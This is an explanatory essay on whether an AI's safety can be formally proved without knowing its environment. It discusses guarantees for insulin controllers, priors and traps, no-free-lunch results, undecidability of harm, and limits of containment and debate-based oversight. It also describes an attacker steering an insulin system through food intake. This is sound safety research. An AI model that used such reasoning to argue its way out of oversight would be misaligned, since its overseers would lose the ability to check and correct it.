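# Can an AI's beneficial behaviour be proved from its internal properties alone, when its environment is unknown?

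## What would be proved, and about what

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program or circuit meets a precise description of what it should do. Chip makers and the makers of some safety-critical software rely on it. Since the early 2000s, some AI safety researchers have hoped to apply it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. They want proof because a very capable AI might leave its makers no chance to correct a mistake, and a proof can cover cases that nobody would think to test. But an AI's good and bad effects occur in a world that its designers know only in part.

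In March 2010, Eliezer Yudkowsky corrected a description of what he hoped to prove about AI. Ben Goertzel, who worked on the open-source AGI project OpenCog, had summarised on his blog Yudkowsky's idea of a "provably Friendly AI", where "Friendly" means roughly beneficial to humans and not destructive to them. The two were colleagues at the Singularity Institute, a research non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky replied that he wanted proofs only about the AI's cognitive processes, which take place inside a highly deterministic CPU, and not "proof of a physically good outcome". His sample theorem was that the AI will try to maximise a certain goal function given its beliefs, and that it will preserve this whole property, including the clause about preserving it, as it rewrites itself. Goertzel printed the reply in a revised version of the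 post, *Creating Predictably Beneficial AGI* (2010).

Goertzel called an AI with such a proof "internally" Friendly, and one whose effects on the world are good "physically" Friendly. Internal Friendliness interested him mainly as a step toward physical Friendliness, and he suspected it was the easier part. His GOLEM design, from the same month, sketches one way for an AI to keep its goal. He imagined aliens who seek out and destroy every planet on which something with an IQ above 1000 appears. An AI that intelligent would get everyone killed even if it were proved internally Friendly and its code had no faults. Goertzel thought a proof of physical Friendliness could reasonably rule out such extreme cases by assumption, so long as the assumption is written down.

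Goertzel and Yudkowsky largely agreed about what a proof can establish. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues accepted that nobody can guarantee the final result of an agent's dealings with its environment. For example, inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue cannot establish that it will beat Garry Kasparov, though inspection might reveal that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones. They thought this weaker knowledge was worth having because an agent whose tactic fails can update its model of the world and try again, whereas an AI that modifies itself may have to make a million code changes in a row without a catastrophic one. This is a good argument for proving things about self-modification, but it holds only if an agent can try again after a tactic fails, which it could not do in Goertzel's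 example of the aliens.

Yudkowsky modelled the internal proof on the verification of computer chips. In his chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he described how engineers prove the validity of a chip that has 155 million transistors and can't be patched afterwards. A human chooses the next lemma, a complex theorem-prover generates the formal steps, and a simple verifier checks them. A proof of ten billion steps is then as reliable as a proof of ten. An AI might combine these abilities when it modifies its own code, and so remain "knowably stable" in its goals through many changes. If each of a million changes carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%. Checked proofs do not accumulate risk in this way. In a 2005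 comment reprinted in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), Yudkowsky wrote that if the axioms are consistent, a long proof has no independent sources of failure.

A chip proof shows that a circuit matches a description of what it should compute. It doesn't cover what people use the computer for. Another comparison in the same chapter, closer to Goertzel's physical Friendliness, is with a civil engineer who shows that a bridge will carry vehicles of up to 30 tons. She doesn't need to predict the strength of an arbitrary structure, because she can choose a design she can analyse and add a safety margin. Her conclusion is about the physical world, but it only covers vehicles within the weight limit.

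### The form of a guarantee

A few terms make the comparison exact. An *agent* receives observations and chooses actions. Its *history* is everything it has seen and done so far, and its *policy* is the rule that gives the next action, or the odds of each action, from that history. The *environment* is everything outside the policy that determines what follows from an action, including people, other agents and the hardware. A *specification* states precisely what counts as acceptable, and "harm" can stand for any breach of it. A guarantee then has this form:

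> For every environment in class M, if the agent follows policy p, the chance of harm is at most e.

M is the *environment class*, the set of environments over which the guarantee is supposed to hold. The bridge engineer's M contains traffic of up to 30 tons. Goertzel's M, once he has stated his assumption, contains universes without those aliens. An *environmental assumption* is a condition that limits M and without which the proof would fail. The agent's *internal properties*, such as its code, weights and goal function, are those one can state without mentioning the environment. Two people can agree that a theorem of this form is true and still disagree about whether it applies, because they disagree about whether the actual world belongs to M. More study of the agent will not settle that, because membership of M is a fact about the world.

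Goertzel's post contains a pair of equations from which the same conclusion follows. In a slightly shortened notation, S is the present state of the system and E that of the environment, while S′ and E′ are their states one step later. Each new state depends on both of the old ones:

S′ = q(S, E)

E′ = r(S, E)

The objective, G, is a function of E over some stretch of time. A proof about the AI's code constrains q, but E changes according to r, which Goertzel thought best to model as random and not fully known. So a proof that G will be high needs some premise about r, unless G is high whatever the environment does. Goertzel found one setting where this problem nearly disappears. If the AI and a population of uploaded human minds all live inside one big computer, r is also code, and physical Friendliness within the simulation becomes a kind of internal Friendliness. Even then, someone outside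 could attack the computer.

A card game illustrates a guarantee of this form. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) studies an agent that faces one of a finite set of environments without knowing which. In the paper's example, a deck has three cards, two of one type and one of the other, and the player must guess which type is in the majority. She may draw as often as she likes, with the same odds at every draw. M has two members, one for each possible deck. A player who guesses after a single draw is wrong one time in three. If she draws three times and goes with the majority, she is wrong seven times in 27. The error never reaches zero, but for any e above zero, enough draws bring it below e, whichever deck is in play. If the dealer swaps decks halfway through, the theorem is still true, but it no longer protects the player because M contains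 no environment in which the deck changes.

MIRI's 2013 piece describes the same thing happening in cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that breaking his encryption system was as hard as factoring a large number. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that the system was much easier to break for an adversary who could trick the user into decrypting a message of the adversary's choosing, a case Rabin's proof had not covered. Other attackers have read secrets from a computer's power consumption or electromagnetic radiation, which most security proofs leave out. MIRI concluded that the word "provable" should never suggest certainty, because a specification may omit something its authors care about and the proof itself may contain an error. It still held that having a proof gives more confidence than not having one.

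### Outputs and outcomes

Suppose a program controls a painkiller pump, and its last step sends the pump the smaller of the proposed dose and a fixed cap. A one-line proof shows that the program never requests more than the cap. This is an *output guarantee*, a proved statement about what the agent computes or emits. Its specification mentions only the agent's actions, so M can include every patient and every hospital, provided the hardware runs the code correctly.

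An *outcome guarantee* is a proved statement about what happens in the world when the agent acts, for instance that the patient keeps breathing. That outcome depends partly on the patient. *Patient-Controlled Analgesia in ICU*, a review, lists advanced age, untreated sleep apnoea and lung disease among the risk factors for depressed breathing, along with kidney or liver impairment, which changes how the body processes opioids. A high dose given quickly to someone unused to opioids also raises the risk. A cap that suits one patient may therefore be too high for another, although the one-line proof is equally valid for both.

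Real systems already have this structure. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) describes a language model that proposes insulin doses but has no direct access to the pump. A hard-coded layer reduces any dose that would push the insulin active in the body above a patient-specific cap. It also blocks everything except background insulin when glucose is near the danger level and falling fast. The paper calls the pump "impervious" to isolated hallucinations by the model, which is fair as a claim about outputs. But the layer estimates active insulin from a decay formula and sets its limits from figures such as the patient's total daily insulin. If those are wrong for a particular person, a dose that satisfies the rule can still be an overdose.

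Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, prove an output guarantee and an outcome guarantee about an insulin controller in a single theorem. The output guarantee is that the infusion rate always lies between zero and the pump's maximum. This follows directly from the control formula, which multiplies the maximum by a number between 0 and 1. The outcome guarantee is that the patient's glucose stays within a safe range for all time, which requires much stronger assumptions. There must be known bounds on four parameters of the patient's metabolism, on the effect of meals, and on the errors in estimating what the sensor cannot measure. The starting state must be suitable, and six inequalities must hold. One requires insulin action at the top of the glucose range to outweigh the worst meal. Another requires the body to clear insulin fast enough, since a pump cannot remove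 it.

Singh and colleagues prove their result about the outcome, the patient's glucose, using the Bergman minimal model. Its three equations for glucose and insulin serve as a *world model*, a mathematical description of how actions change the environment. The paper calls the controller "model-free" because it does not require identifying a model for each patient. If a patient eats more than the assumed maximum, or their body departs from the three equations, the proved limit on the pump still holds, but the proof about glucose no longer applies.

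A system can try to detect such departures while it runs. In *GlucOS*, Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024) built an insulin delivery system that seven people have used. Its dosing function is 25 lines of formally verified code, compared with 1,192 lines of JavaScript in an existing open-source system. Their stated assumptions are that the programming language's type system is correct and that nobody has attacked the operating system, the glucose sensor or the pump hardware. They also added a "biological invariant", a running check that compares how the patient's metabolism should behave with how it does behave. A mismatch suggests a potentially catastrophic failure. The check is valuable because it tests an assumption about the environment during use, but an alarm comes after the patient has received some of the insulin.

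### Priors, realizability and traps

The card player's guarantee held for each deck separately. Many theorems about learning agents instead assume a *prior*, the weights an agent gives to possible environments before it sees any data. Bordais and Raskin give their player a prior of one quarter on the deck with two cards of type 1 and three quarters on the deck with two of type 2. Bayes' rule raises the weight on the second deck to 6/7 if she draws a card of type 2 and lowers it to 3/5 if she draws a card of type 1.

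A prior over environments allows a guarantee about the average chance of harm. That guarantee also limits the chance of harm in any single environment to which the prior gives enough weight. Suppose the average, weighted by the prior, is a. An environment with weight w contributes w times its own chance of harm to that average, so its own chance of harm is at most a/w. If the average is 0.1%, an environment with a weight of one tenth has at most a 1% chance of harm. With a weight of one thousandth, the bound is 100%, which rules nothing out. If an environment has zero weight, the agent could cause harm there every time without affecting the average.

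This is why so many proofs assume *realizability*, that the true environment is among those to which the prior gives weight. If the prior gives the true environment zero weight, no amount of experience can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old weight by a likelihood. The assumption is strong for an agent in the real world, because the agent is smaller than the world it would have to describe. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) adds a complication. Standard models let the environment respond to what the agent does, but markets, institutions and other agents also respond to what they expect it to do, and hence to its policy. Goertzel's aliens are a related but unusual case, because they react to how intelligent the AI is before it has done anything.

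A *trap* is a situation, such as death, from which no later action can recover. Not every irreversible action leads to a trap. Nobody can remove insulin once the pump has delivered it, but a patient who notices in time can eat some sugar. Traps create a dilemma for a learning agent because it usually finds out what an action does by trying it. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) states that, in general environments, an agent that is to learn the best policy in the long run must eventually explore every finite sequence of actions, including those that lead to traps. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward under a very broad prior, may stop exploring earlier, and whether it avoids traps or enters them depends on that prior. The paper's remedy is for the agent to hand over some decisions to a *mentor*, a trusted person or policy.

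### Rare, adversarial, or outside known physics

"Unanticipated" covers several situations that call for different treatment. One is a rare environment that the designers have described. It can belong to M and use up part of e, if someone has estimated its frequency correctly. For example, the insulin theorem of Singh and colleagues requires firm bounds on estimation error, which the paper sets at three standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, about one in 370 falls outside these bounds. For a sensor that takes a reading every five minutes, that is about once every 31 hours.

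An *adversarial* environment is one that a real opponent, or a mathematician looking for the worst case, has chosen to make the given agent fail. Showing that a failure is rare is then not enough, since an opponent can bring about a one-in-a-million situation on purpose. Venugopalan and colleagues consider an attacker who serves a diabetic restaurant customer carefully calculated amounts of carbohydrate, and so steers the sensor readings and the insulin commands without touching the device. Their defence doesn't depend on how often this happens, because the machine-learning component can deliver at most three hours' worth of background insulin in advance, whatever it predicts. Any guarantee against opponents must likewise show that e holds in the worst member of M, not just on average over a prior.

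The remaining possibility is an environment outside known physics, which the designers cannot include in M because they cannot describe it. Goertzel thought that at best one could prove an AI physically Friendly in the sense in which someone in the 1800s could have proved nuclear weapons impossible. Every step of such a proof could have been valid, but it would have started from the laws of physics as people then understood them.

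*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects more broadly that people treat advance figures for real-world systems as estimates, never as guarantees. This seems right about the claim that a particular agent will be safe in our world, since that claim rests on the empirical premise that our world is in M. The objection doesn't affect the theorem, which makes no claim about whether our world is in M. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) similarly point out in *Probing the Improbable* that an expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe is giving its probability on condition that the argument is sound. Suppose a proof puts the chance of harm at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that a premise about the environment is false. Nobody has calculated the risk this adds, and it could be a million times larger than the figure in the theorem.

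## Theorems against a guarantee that covers every environment

A guarantee that assumes nothing about the environment must hold when M is the set of all environments. Such a guarantee cannot put a useful limit on harm. Suppose an agent must choose one of n actions, and M includes n environments that look exactly alike until it chooses. For each i from 1 to n, action i is catastrophic in environment i and the other actions are harmless.

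The agent's history before the choice is the same in all n environments, so its policy gives each action the same probability in all of them. Let pᵢ be the probability of action i. In environment i the agent causes harm exactly when it takes action i, so the chance of harm there is pᵢ. The n probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one environment the chance of harm is 1/n or more. A deterministic policy always takes the same action after the same history, so it is certain to cause harm in the environment where that action is harmful.

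This argument assumes only that the agent's action probabilities add up to 1. Better goals or longer deliberation can change which actions are likely, but not the sum. More observation doesn't help either if the agent would see the same things in all n environments. Yet each environment has n − 1 harmless actions, and anyone who knew which environment was real could pick one.

Refusing to act does not remove the risk, because "do nothing" is one of the n actions and is catastrophic in one of the environments. For example, an insulin controller that never delivers anything cannot cause an overdose, but a patient with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin will die. The policy with the lowest worst-case risk is to choose at random with equal odds, which makes the chance of harm exactly 1/n in every environment. Few people would want a doctor to choose treatments this way, which is a first sign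 that the worst case over all environments is a poor guide to action.

With a hundred actions, a risk of 1/n is only 1%, but the risk grows with repetition. A table could list the agent's most likely action after every possible history. In one possible environment, the listed action always leads to a trap and every other action lets the agent continue. If there are 10 actions, the most likely one has a probability of at least 0.1, so the agent's chance of surviving is at most 0.9 at each step and at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, over 50 steps. A deterministic agent falls into the trap at the first step. The environment's rules never change, and someone who had the table could get through all 50 steps unharmed.

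### No free lunch

If the n environments above count equally, no policy does better on average than any other. The average chance of harm is (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n, which is 1/n for every policy.

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a much more general result of this kind about search. They considered a finite set of points, each assigned one of a finite set of values. An algorithm examines the points one at a time, without repeats, and its score depends only on the values it finds. Averaged over all possible assignments of values to points, any two algorithms score the same after the same number of steps. An algorithm that moves toward higher values is therefore no better, on average, at finding the highest value than one that moves toward lower values or picks points at random.

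An example with three points, each with a cost of 0 or 1, shows why. There are eight possible assignments of costs. Whatever costs an algorithm sees at the first two points, two assignments remain, one with a 0 at the third point and one with a 1, so it has learned nothing about the third cost.

In a later chapter, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert writes a search algorithm's performance as a sum over all possible problems. Each term multiplies a number describing how the algorithm behaves on a problem by the probability that the problem occurs. A complete proof about the algorithm's code fixes only the first number in each term, but performance depends on how these numbers match the probabilities.

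The theorems have limits that matter for safety. Wolpert treats the equal weighting of all problems as a mathematical tool, without claiming that it describes the world. The theorems also concern averages, and Wolpert and Macready note that they do not directly address worst-case comparisons. One algorithm may beat another by a wide margin on a few problems and lose to it narrowly on many. A cautious agent might fit this pattern, doing slightly worse in most environments to avoid disaster in a few, and the theorems do not rule this out. Their setting also contains no traps, since examining a bad point uses only one step.

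### Priors that keep an agent from learning

A learning agent can start from a prior that favours simple environments instead of weighting all environments equally, and for pure prediction this works very well. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) explains how a mixture of all computable hypotheses comes to predict every computable sequence correctly. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, add that the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence. That length depends on the choice of a universal Turing machine, roughly a programming language, but only up to a constant, so a bad choice adds a limited number of errors.

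AIXI, the theoretical agent from the previous section, extends this method from prediction to action. Its prior gives some weight to every computable environment, so realizability holds in all of them. Researchers conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every such environment, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts. The conjecture was false, and Leike and Hutter showed that the prior can badly mislead the agent.

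"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" starts from any computable policy, however foolish, and constructs an environment that matches the predictions of an ordinary universal prior for as long as the agent follows that policy. If the agent ever deviates, it receives a reward of 0 forever, which the paper calls "hell". The paper's "dogmatic prior" mixes this environment with the ordinary universal prior in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is a small number. While the agent follows the policy, both parts of the mixture predict the same observations, so Bayes' rule never shifts weight from one to the other.

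With ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure that any deviation leads to hell. On a scale from 0 to 1, it expects at most 0.0099 from deviating, even if deviating would actually earn it a reward of 1 forever. It will follow the foolish policy as long as it ordinarily expects more than 0.01 from doing so. In one of the paper's examples, the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets every third bit right. The agent therefore scores one third, which is less than the half it would score by tossing a coin.

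This agent has the kind of internal property that Yudkowsky wanted to prove. At every step it maximises its expected reward given its beliefs, which it updates by Bayes' rule. Its prior gives weight to the true environment, but it never takes the actions that would show that its fear is unfounded. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes another prior, the "Gödel prior", which prevents AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing time, from taking any action.

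Leike and Hutter call the Turing machines behind such priors unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring a short translation between a proposed machine and a trusted one doesn't solve this, because someone must still choose the trusted machine. The translation to a dogmatic machine can also be short, since with ε = 0.01 any program for the ordinary machine runs on the dogmatic one with only seven extra bits. The result has exceptions. An agent that cares only about its next reward ignores the threat of hell. And a Bayesian agent that looks far enough ahead learns to act optimally in the class of finite environments where it can always get back to any state.

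The same paper shows that a weaker claim, that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, is true of every policy when all computable environments are considered. The claim therefore doesn't distinguish one policy from another. It holds because, for any policy and any rival, there is an environment that gives maximal reward forever to the policy's choice at the point where the two first differ, and no reward to the rival's. Leike and Hutter also apply the construction to AIXI, with an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 forever. This is the deterministic case of the argument about n actions.

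### Exploration and destruction

An agent can overcome a bad prior by exploring more. With Thompson sampling, for example, the agent repeatedly picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, showed that such exploration can harm the agent. They consider agents that are "asymptotically optimal", meaning that in every computable environment, the agent's expected future reward approaches the best it could get from its present position. This is a weak standard, because an agent in a trap meets it if no policy could do better from there.

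Cohen and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning no way to collect almost the maximum reward forever. Under this assumption, an agent with the stronger form of the guarantee makes every event either happen or become inaccessible, with probability 1. "Inaccessible" means that, from some time on, the agent has no recognisable, recurring opportunity to bring the event about with any fixed chance of success. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that loses this ability "incapacitated", because self-destruction takes so little power that an advanced agent in the real world must have lost a great deal of its power to act if it cannot do it.

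The proof depends on showing that the agent must try everything. Suppose it would carry out some risky plan only four times, although the opportunity keeps coming back. A second environment could be identical to the true one until the agent completes the plan a fifth time, after which every reward is maximal. The agent sees the same things in both environments, so it behaves the same in both and never makes the fifth attempt. It therefore never gets the maximal rewards in the second environment, so it is not optimal there, which contradicts the guarantee. The same reasoning applies to any finite number of attempts, so the agent must carry out the plan infinitely often. If each attempt has at least an ε chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving k attempts is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows.

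This result differs from the argument about n actions because it concerns the true environment, which nobody designed to defeat the agent. The agent takes real risks because the guarantee requires it to perform well even in imaginary heavens. Still, the theorem gives no date for the destruction, which might come long after anyone has stopped using the agent. It also applies only to agents with the guarantee, which AIXI lacks.

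A simplified example from the paper shows why AIXI may stop exploring. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5, while action 1 gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent starts out assigning a probability of 0.5 to that time never coming. Trying action 1 once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets no reward, it becomes at least 102/103 sure that action 1 will never give one. Another attempt then has an expected value of at most about 0.455, so the agent stops trying action 1. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable.

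But the agent's decision to stop was sound only if its prior was. The dogmatic prior also stops an agent from exploring, with absurd results. An agent that must do well in every environment has to try dangerous things, and one that avoids them relies on untested beliefs about its environment.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* concludes that an agent in fully general environments needs some outside guidance to be safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) show in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that occasional guidance is not enough in the worst case. They studied an agent that can ask a mentor what to do, and assumed that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in similar situations. If the share of cases in which the agent asks falls towards zero over time, its worst-case chance of catastrophe still approaches certainty, even though the mentor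 would avoid catastrophe altogether.

The construction represents situations as points on a line divided into many short sections. Each section has one safe action and one slightly risky one, and knowing which is which in one section doesn't help in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million decisions, and the agent has asked for help in a tenth of the sections. It must guess in the rest, and it guesses wrong about 450,000 times. If risk rises and falls as fast as the standard version of the construction allows, a wrong guess carries an average risk of one in 40,000. The agent's chance of getting through all of them is about one in 77,000, even though no single decision is very dangerous. The agent never learns which guesses were wrong because it cannot observe the risks it is taking.

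### Guarantees across all goals

A guarantee that covers every goal can also be too strong. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider an agent in a single finite environment where it can always reach any state from any other. Its policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state and the goal. They show that if the policy is not optimal, then for any fraction of the best possible success rate, however small, there is some goal on which the agent achieves less than that fraction.

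The proof takes a goal at which the agent is slightly worse than the best policy and builds a longer task by repeating it, with a return to the starting point each time. If the agent succeeds 99% as often as the best policy on one attempt, it succeeds less than half as often at completing the goal 69 times in a row. The theorem concerns competence, and failing at a long task is not necessarily harmful. But it shows that a small shortfall rules out any uniform guarantee for tasks of unlimited length, even when the environment has no traps.

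Lu and colleagues respond by certifying an agent piece by piece. Their method checks how accurately the agent's choices reflect the result of one action in one state, and certifies nothing else. Even this limited check needs the true probability of that result, from a simulator or recorded data, and nobody has that figure when the environment is unknown.

### The objection that the worst cases are contrived

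An obvious objection is that these environments will never occur in practice. An environment set up so that whichever action the agent's policy favours causes harm looks like a mathematician's invention, and engineers do not design for it.

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) shows that such worlds cannot, in general, be excluded for being too complicated. For any computable predictor, there is a computable sequence that it gets wrong at every step. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and outputting the opposite of each prediction, so it is longer than the predictor by only a small fixed amount. If the predictor makes random choices, the program outputs whichever symbol the predictor is less likely to name, and the predictor does no better than a coin flip. The 50-step trap is built the same way, so excluding it as too complex would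 require assuming that the world is simpler than the agent.

The objection from simplicity is strong for accidents but weak for deliberate attacks. A program that contains a working copy of a particular agent and triggers a trap on the agent's most likely action does not arise by accident, but an opponent who stole the agent's code could build one. If the agent chooses at random, using numbers the opponent can't see, the opponent can't predict its action with certainty, but by the first argument the agent's worst-case risk is still at least 1/n.

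A sharpened no-free-lunch theorem makes the objection more precise. Igel and Toussaint discuss it in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. It states that all algorithms perform equally on a set of equally likely problems only if the set is "closed under permutation", meaning that shuffling which point has which cost in any problem in the set always produces a problem that is also in the set. Such sets are a negligible share of all possible sets, and the classes of problems that matter in practice are unlikely to be among them. In a real landscape, for example, neighbouring points tend to have similar heights, and shuffling destroys this pattern.

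The set of n environments at the start of this section is closed under permutation, because shuffling the actions only changes which action is catastrophic. Removing one environment breaks this symmetry. If the designers can rule out the environment in which action 3 is catastrophic, an agent that always takes action 3 has no chance of causing harm in any of the remaining environments, so the worst-case risk falls from 1/n to zero. If they can't rule it out but give it a probability of one in a million, the agent's overall chance of causing harm is one in a million.

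This is a large gain from assuming that an environment is improbable, but the assumption has to specify which environment. Wolpert points out that knowing only that some problems are more likely than others gives no reason to choose one algorithm over another. Similarly, designers who know that one of the n environments is impossible, but not which one, cannot tell which action is safe. They need to know something about action 3 that they can't learn from the agent's code.

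Sceptics also make an assumption when they weight all sequences equally. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) cites the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who objected that this weighting contradicts the basic principle of inductive reasoning. It implies that the past is no guide to the future and that, with probability one, no computer could generate the sequence we observe. Hardly anyone believes this about the world. The paper still holds that anyone who chooses a different weighting should justify it. People can often do this for a bridge or an insulin pump, using measurements and long experience, but it is harder to do for an agent that will meet situations nobody has measured, or create new ones itself.

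Assumptions also differ in how much harm they do when they are false. Cohen and colleagues compare the usual assumption that measurement noise follows a bell curve with the assumption of ergodicity, under which an agent can always get from any state to any other. An algorithm designed for bell-curve noise often does only slightly worse when the noise has another shape. One that relies on ergodicity may fail catastrophically when the assumption is false, because it explores as if there were no traps and every mistake were reversible.

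*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) states an assumption of this kind explicitly. A shield is a program that permits only those actions it calculates to be safe enough. The agent might reach a state that is not yet unsafe but in which the shield finds no safe action, and the proof does not cover that case. The paper therefore assumes that a shielded agent cannot reach such a "stuck" state from its starting point. The proof can then proceed one step at a time from a safe start. Because the assumption is explicit, designers can check it against their model of the system.

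### Why output guarantees survive

The argument about n actions does not rule out output guarantees, such as the cap on the painkiller pump, because they hold in all n environments. One can also prove that an agent always takes an action from an approved list, or that it correctly maximises expected reward under its prior.

Such a proof does not by itself show that the agent will do no harm. If the approved list contains any action at all, even just "do nothing", there is an environment in which that action is catastrophic. The agent can satisfy the output guarantee in that environment and still cause harm, so proving safety requires a further premise, such as that doses below the cap are safe for this patient.

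Output guarantees are still useful, because the further premise may be much easier to establish than a claim about everything the agent might do. A doctor can say which doses are safe for a patient without knowing anything about the program that proposes them. This works best when harm depends on a few measurable quantities, as it does with a pump. It works much less well for an agent that gives advice or writes software, since the same sentence can help one reader and harm another. A limit on outputs also only restricts what the agent may do. To be beneficial, the agent must do something useful, and what is useful depends on the environment as much as what is harmful does.

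### What the theorems imply for real systems

The argument about n actions applies to a thermostat, a surgeon and a superintelligent machine, so none of them can be sure of avoiding harm in every conceivable environment. The theorem therefore does not show which of the three is dangerous, and it is no reason to prefer human decisions to those of machines. People trust surgeons because of what they know about surgeons and the operating theatres they work in.

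The theorems are more useful for checking proofs. If someone claims to have proved from an agent's code alone that its actions will turn out well, we can check whether the proof covers an environment in which the agent's first action is catastrophic. Either the proof excludes this environment, and so assumes something about the world, or its conclusion is about something other than outcomes. Wolpert applies a similar check to the many results in learning theory that seem to favour one algorithm whatever the world is like. These results often hold the unknown truth fixed and average over the data that might have appeared, but a user has to infer the truth from the data that did appear. That inference requires an assumption about which truths are likely.

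These theorems don't establish how often a real agent will fail, or whether a guarantee is possible for a narrower class of environments, which is the case that matters to engineers. They hold even if the person attempting the proof knows exactly what the agent would do after every possible history. For some programs, no general method can supply that knowledge.

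## Theorems on whether safety can be checked at all

The argument about n actions shows that no agent is safe in every environment. People often confuse this with a different claim, that no procedure can tell, for every agent and environment, whether harm will occur. The second claim holds even if the procedure is given the agent's complete code and a complete description of its environment. It follows from a theorem about computer programs that Alan Turing proved in the 1930s.

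### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs stop and others run forever. If a program stops, running it will eventually show this, but a program that has run for a year might still stop the next day. The *halting problem* is to find a procedure that takes any program and input and always determines correctly, in finite time, whether the program stops on that input. Turing proved that no such procedure exists.

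Suppose a program D could always determine whether any given program would stop on a given input. A programmer could then use D to write a program G that takes another program's code as its input. G loops forever if D outputs that the other program would stop when run on its own code, and stops if D outputs that it would not. When G runs on its own code, it therefore does the opposite of D's output. D is wrong about G, so D cannot exist.

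Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to any property that depends only on a program's outputs for each input, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. No procedure can decide such a property for all programs. The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, as Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. For example, anyone can check whether a machine's description has at most 100 states by counting them.

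Multiplication illustrates the proof. To find out whether a program M stops on some input, we can write a new program that first runs M on that input and, if M stops, multiplies two numbers. The new program multiplies correctly if M stops and never outputs anything if M doesn't. A procedure that could always tell whether a program multiplies correctly would therefore solve the halting problem.

### From halting to harm

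The same method works for harm. Given any program P, we can build an agent that simulates P one step at a time and takes a harmful action if and only if P stops. A procedure that could tell, for every agent and environment, whether harm will ever occur would therefore solve the halting problem. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) made an early argument of this kind in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. Nayebi (2025) uses the same kind of argument in Proposition 4 of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. That paper mainly presents a design for an agent that defers to people, but Proposition 4 concerns agents that a hacker may have altered. It shows that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever violating the paper's conditions for deference.

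The environment in this proof is trivial and the checker knows everything about it, so the difficulty doesn't come from ignorance of the world. The difficulty can also arise when the agent is trivial. Suppose an agent's code only makes it press a button once a minute, and its environment contains a machine that runs P and connects the button to a bomb if P stops. Anyone can understand this agent completely, yet harm occurs if and only if P stops.

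Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes part of Alfonseca and colleagues' conclusion, finding that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether traits such as being contained or moral are decidable. For example, the same program may be contained on an isolated computer but not on one with an internet connection, so containment isn't a property of the program's outputs alone. The argument from P avoids this problem because it specifies the environment and doesn't use Rice's theorem.

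Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a program that must never open a certain safe. The program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. It obeys the rule if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true. The program passes every test of up to a million steps, but nobody can currently certify it.

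If a program ever breaks the rule "never open the safe", anyone who watches for long enough will see it happen, but no general method can confirm that a program obeys the rule. Pérez-Acle shows that the rule "every customer eventually gets an answer" is harder to check, because no general method can confirm either obedience or violation. A customer who has waited a year may still get an answer tomorrow, and answering one customer doesn't guarantee that the next will get an answer. This matters because beneficial behaviour requires an agent to get useful things done as well as avoid harm.

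Some researchers hope that AI systems can help people check other AI systems, for instance by debating each other. In Corollary 1, Nayebi models such a protocol as an *oracle*, a black box that instantly answers certain questions, and allows the agents to consult it too. Emil Post showed in 1944 that programs with an oracle have their own halting problem, which no program with the same oracle can solve. Whether harm occurs therefore remains undecidable. For debate the reason is simpler. Nayebi points out that an ordinary program can check a debate's transcript and always finish, so access to such transcripts doesn't let programs solve any problem that ordinary programs cannot. The corollary mistakenly classes "harm occurs" as a claim about all times, whereas its own proof shows that this is true of "harm never occurs", but the mistake doesn't affect the undecidability.

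### Checking for a limited time

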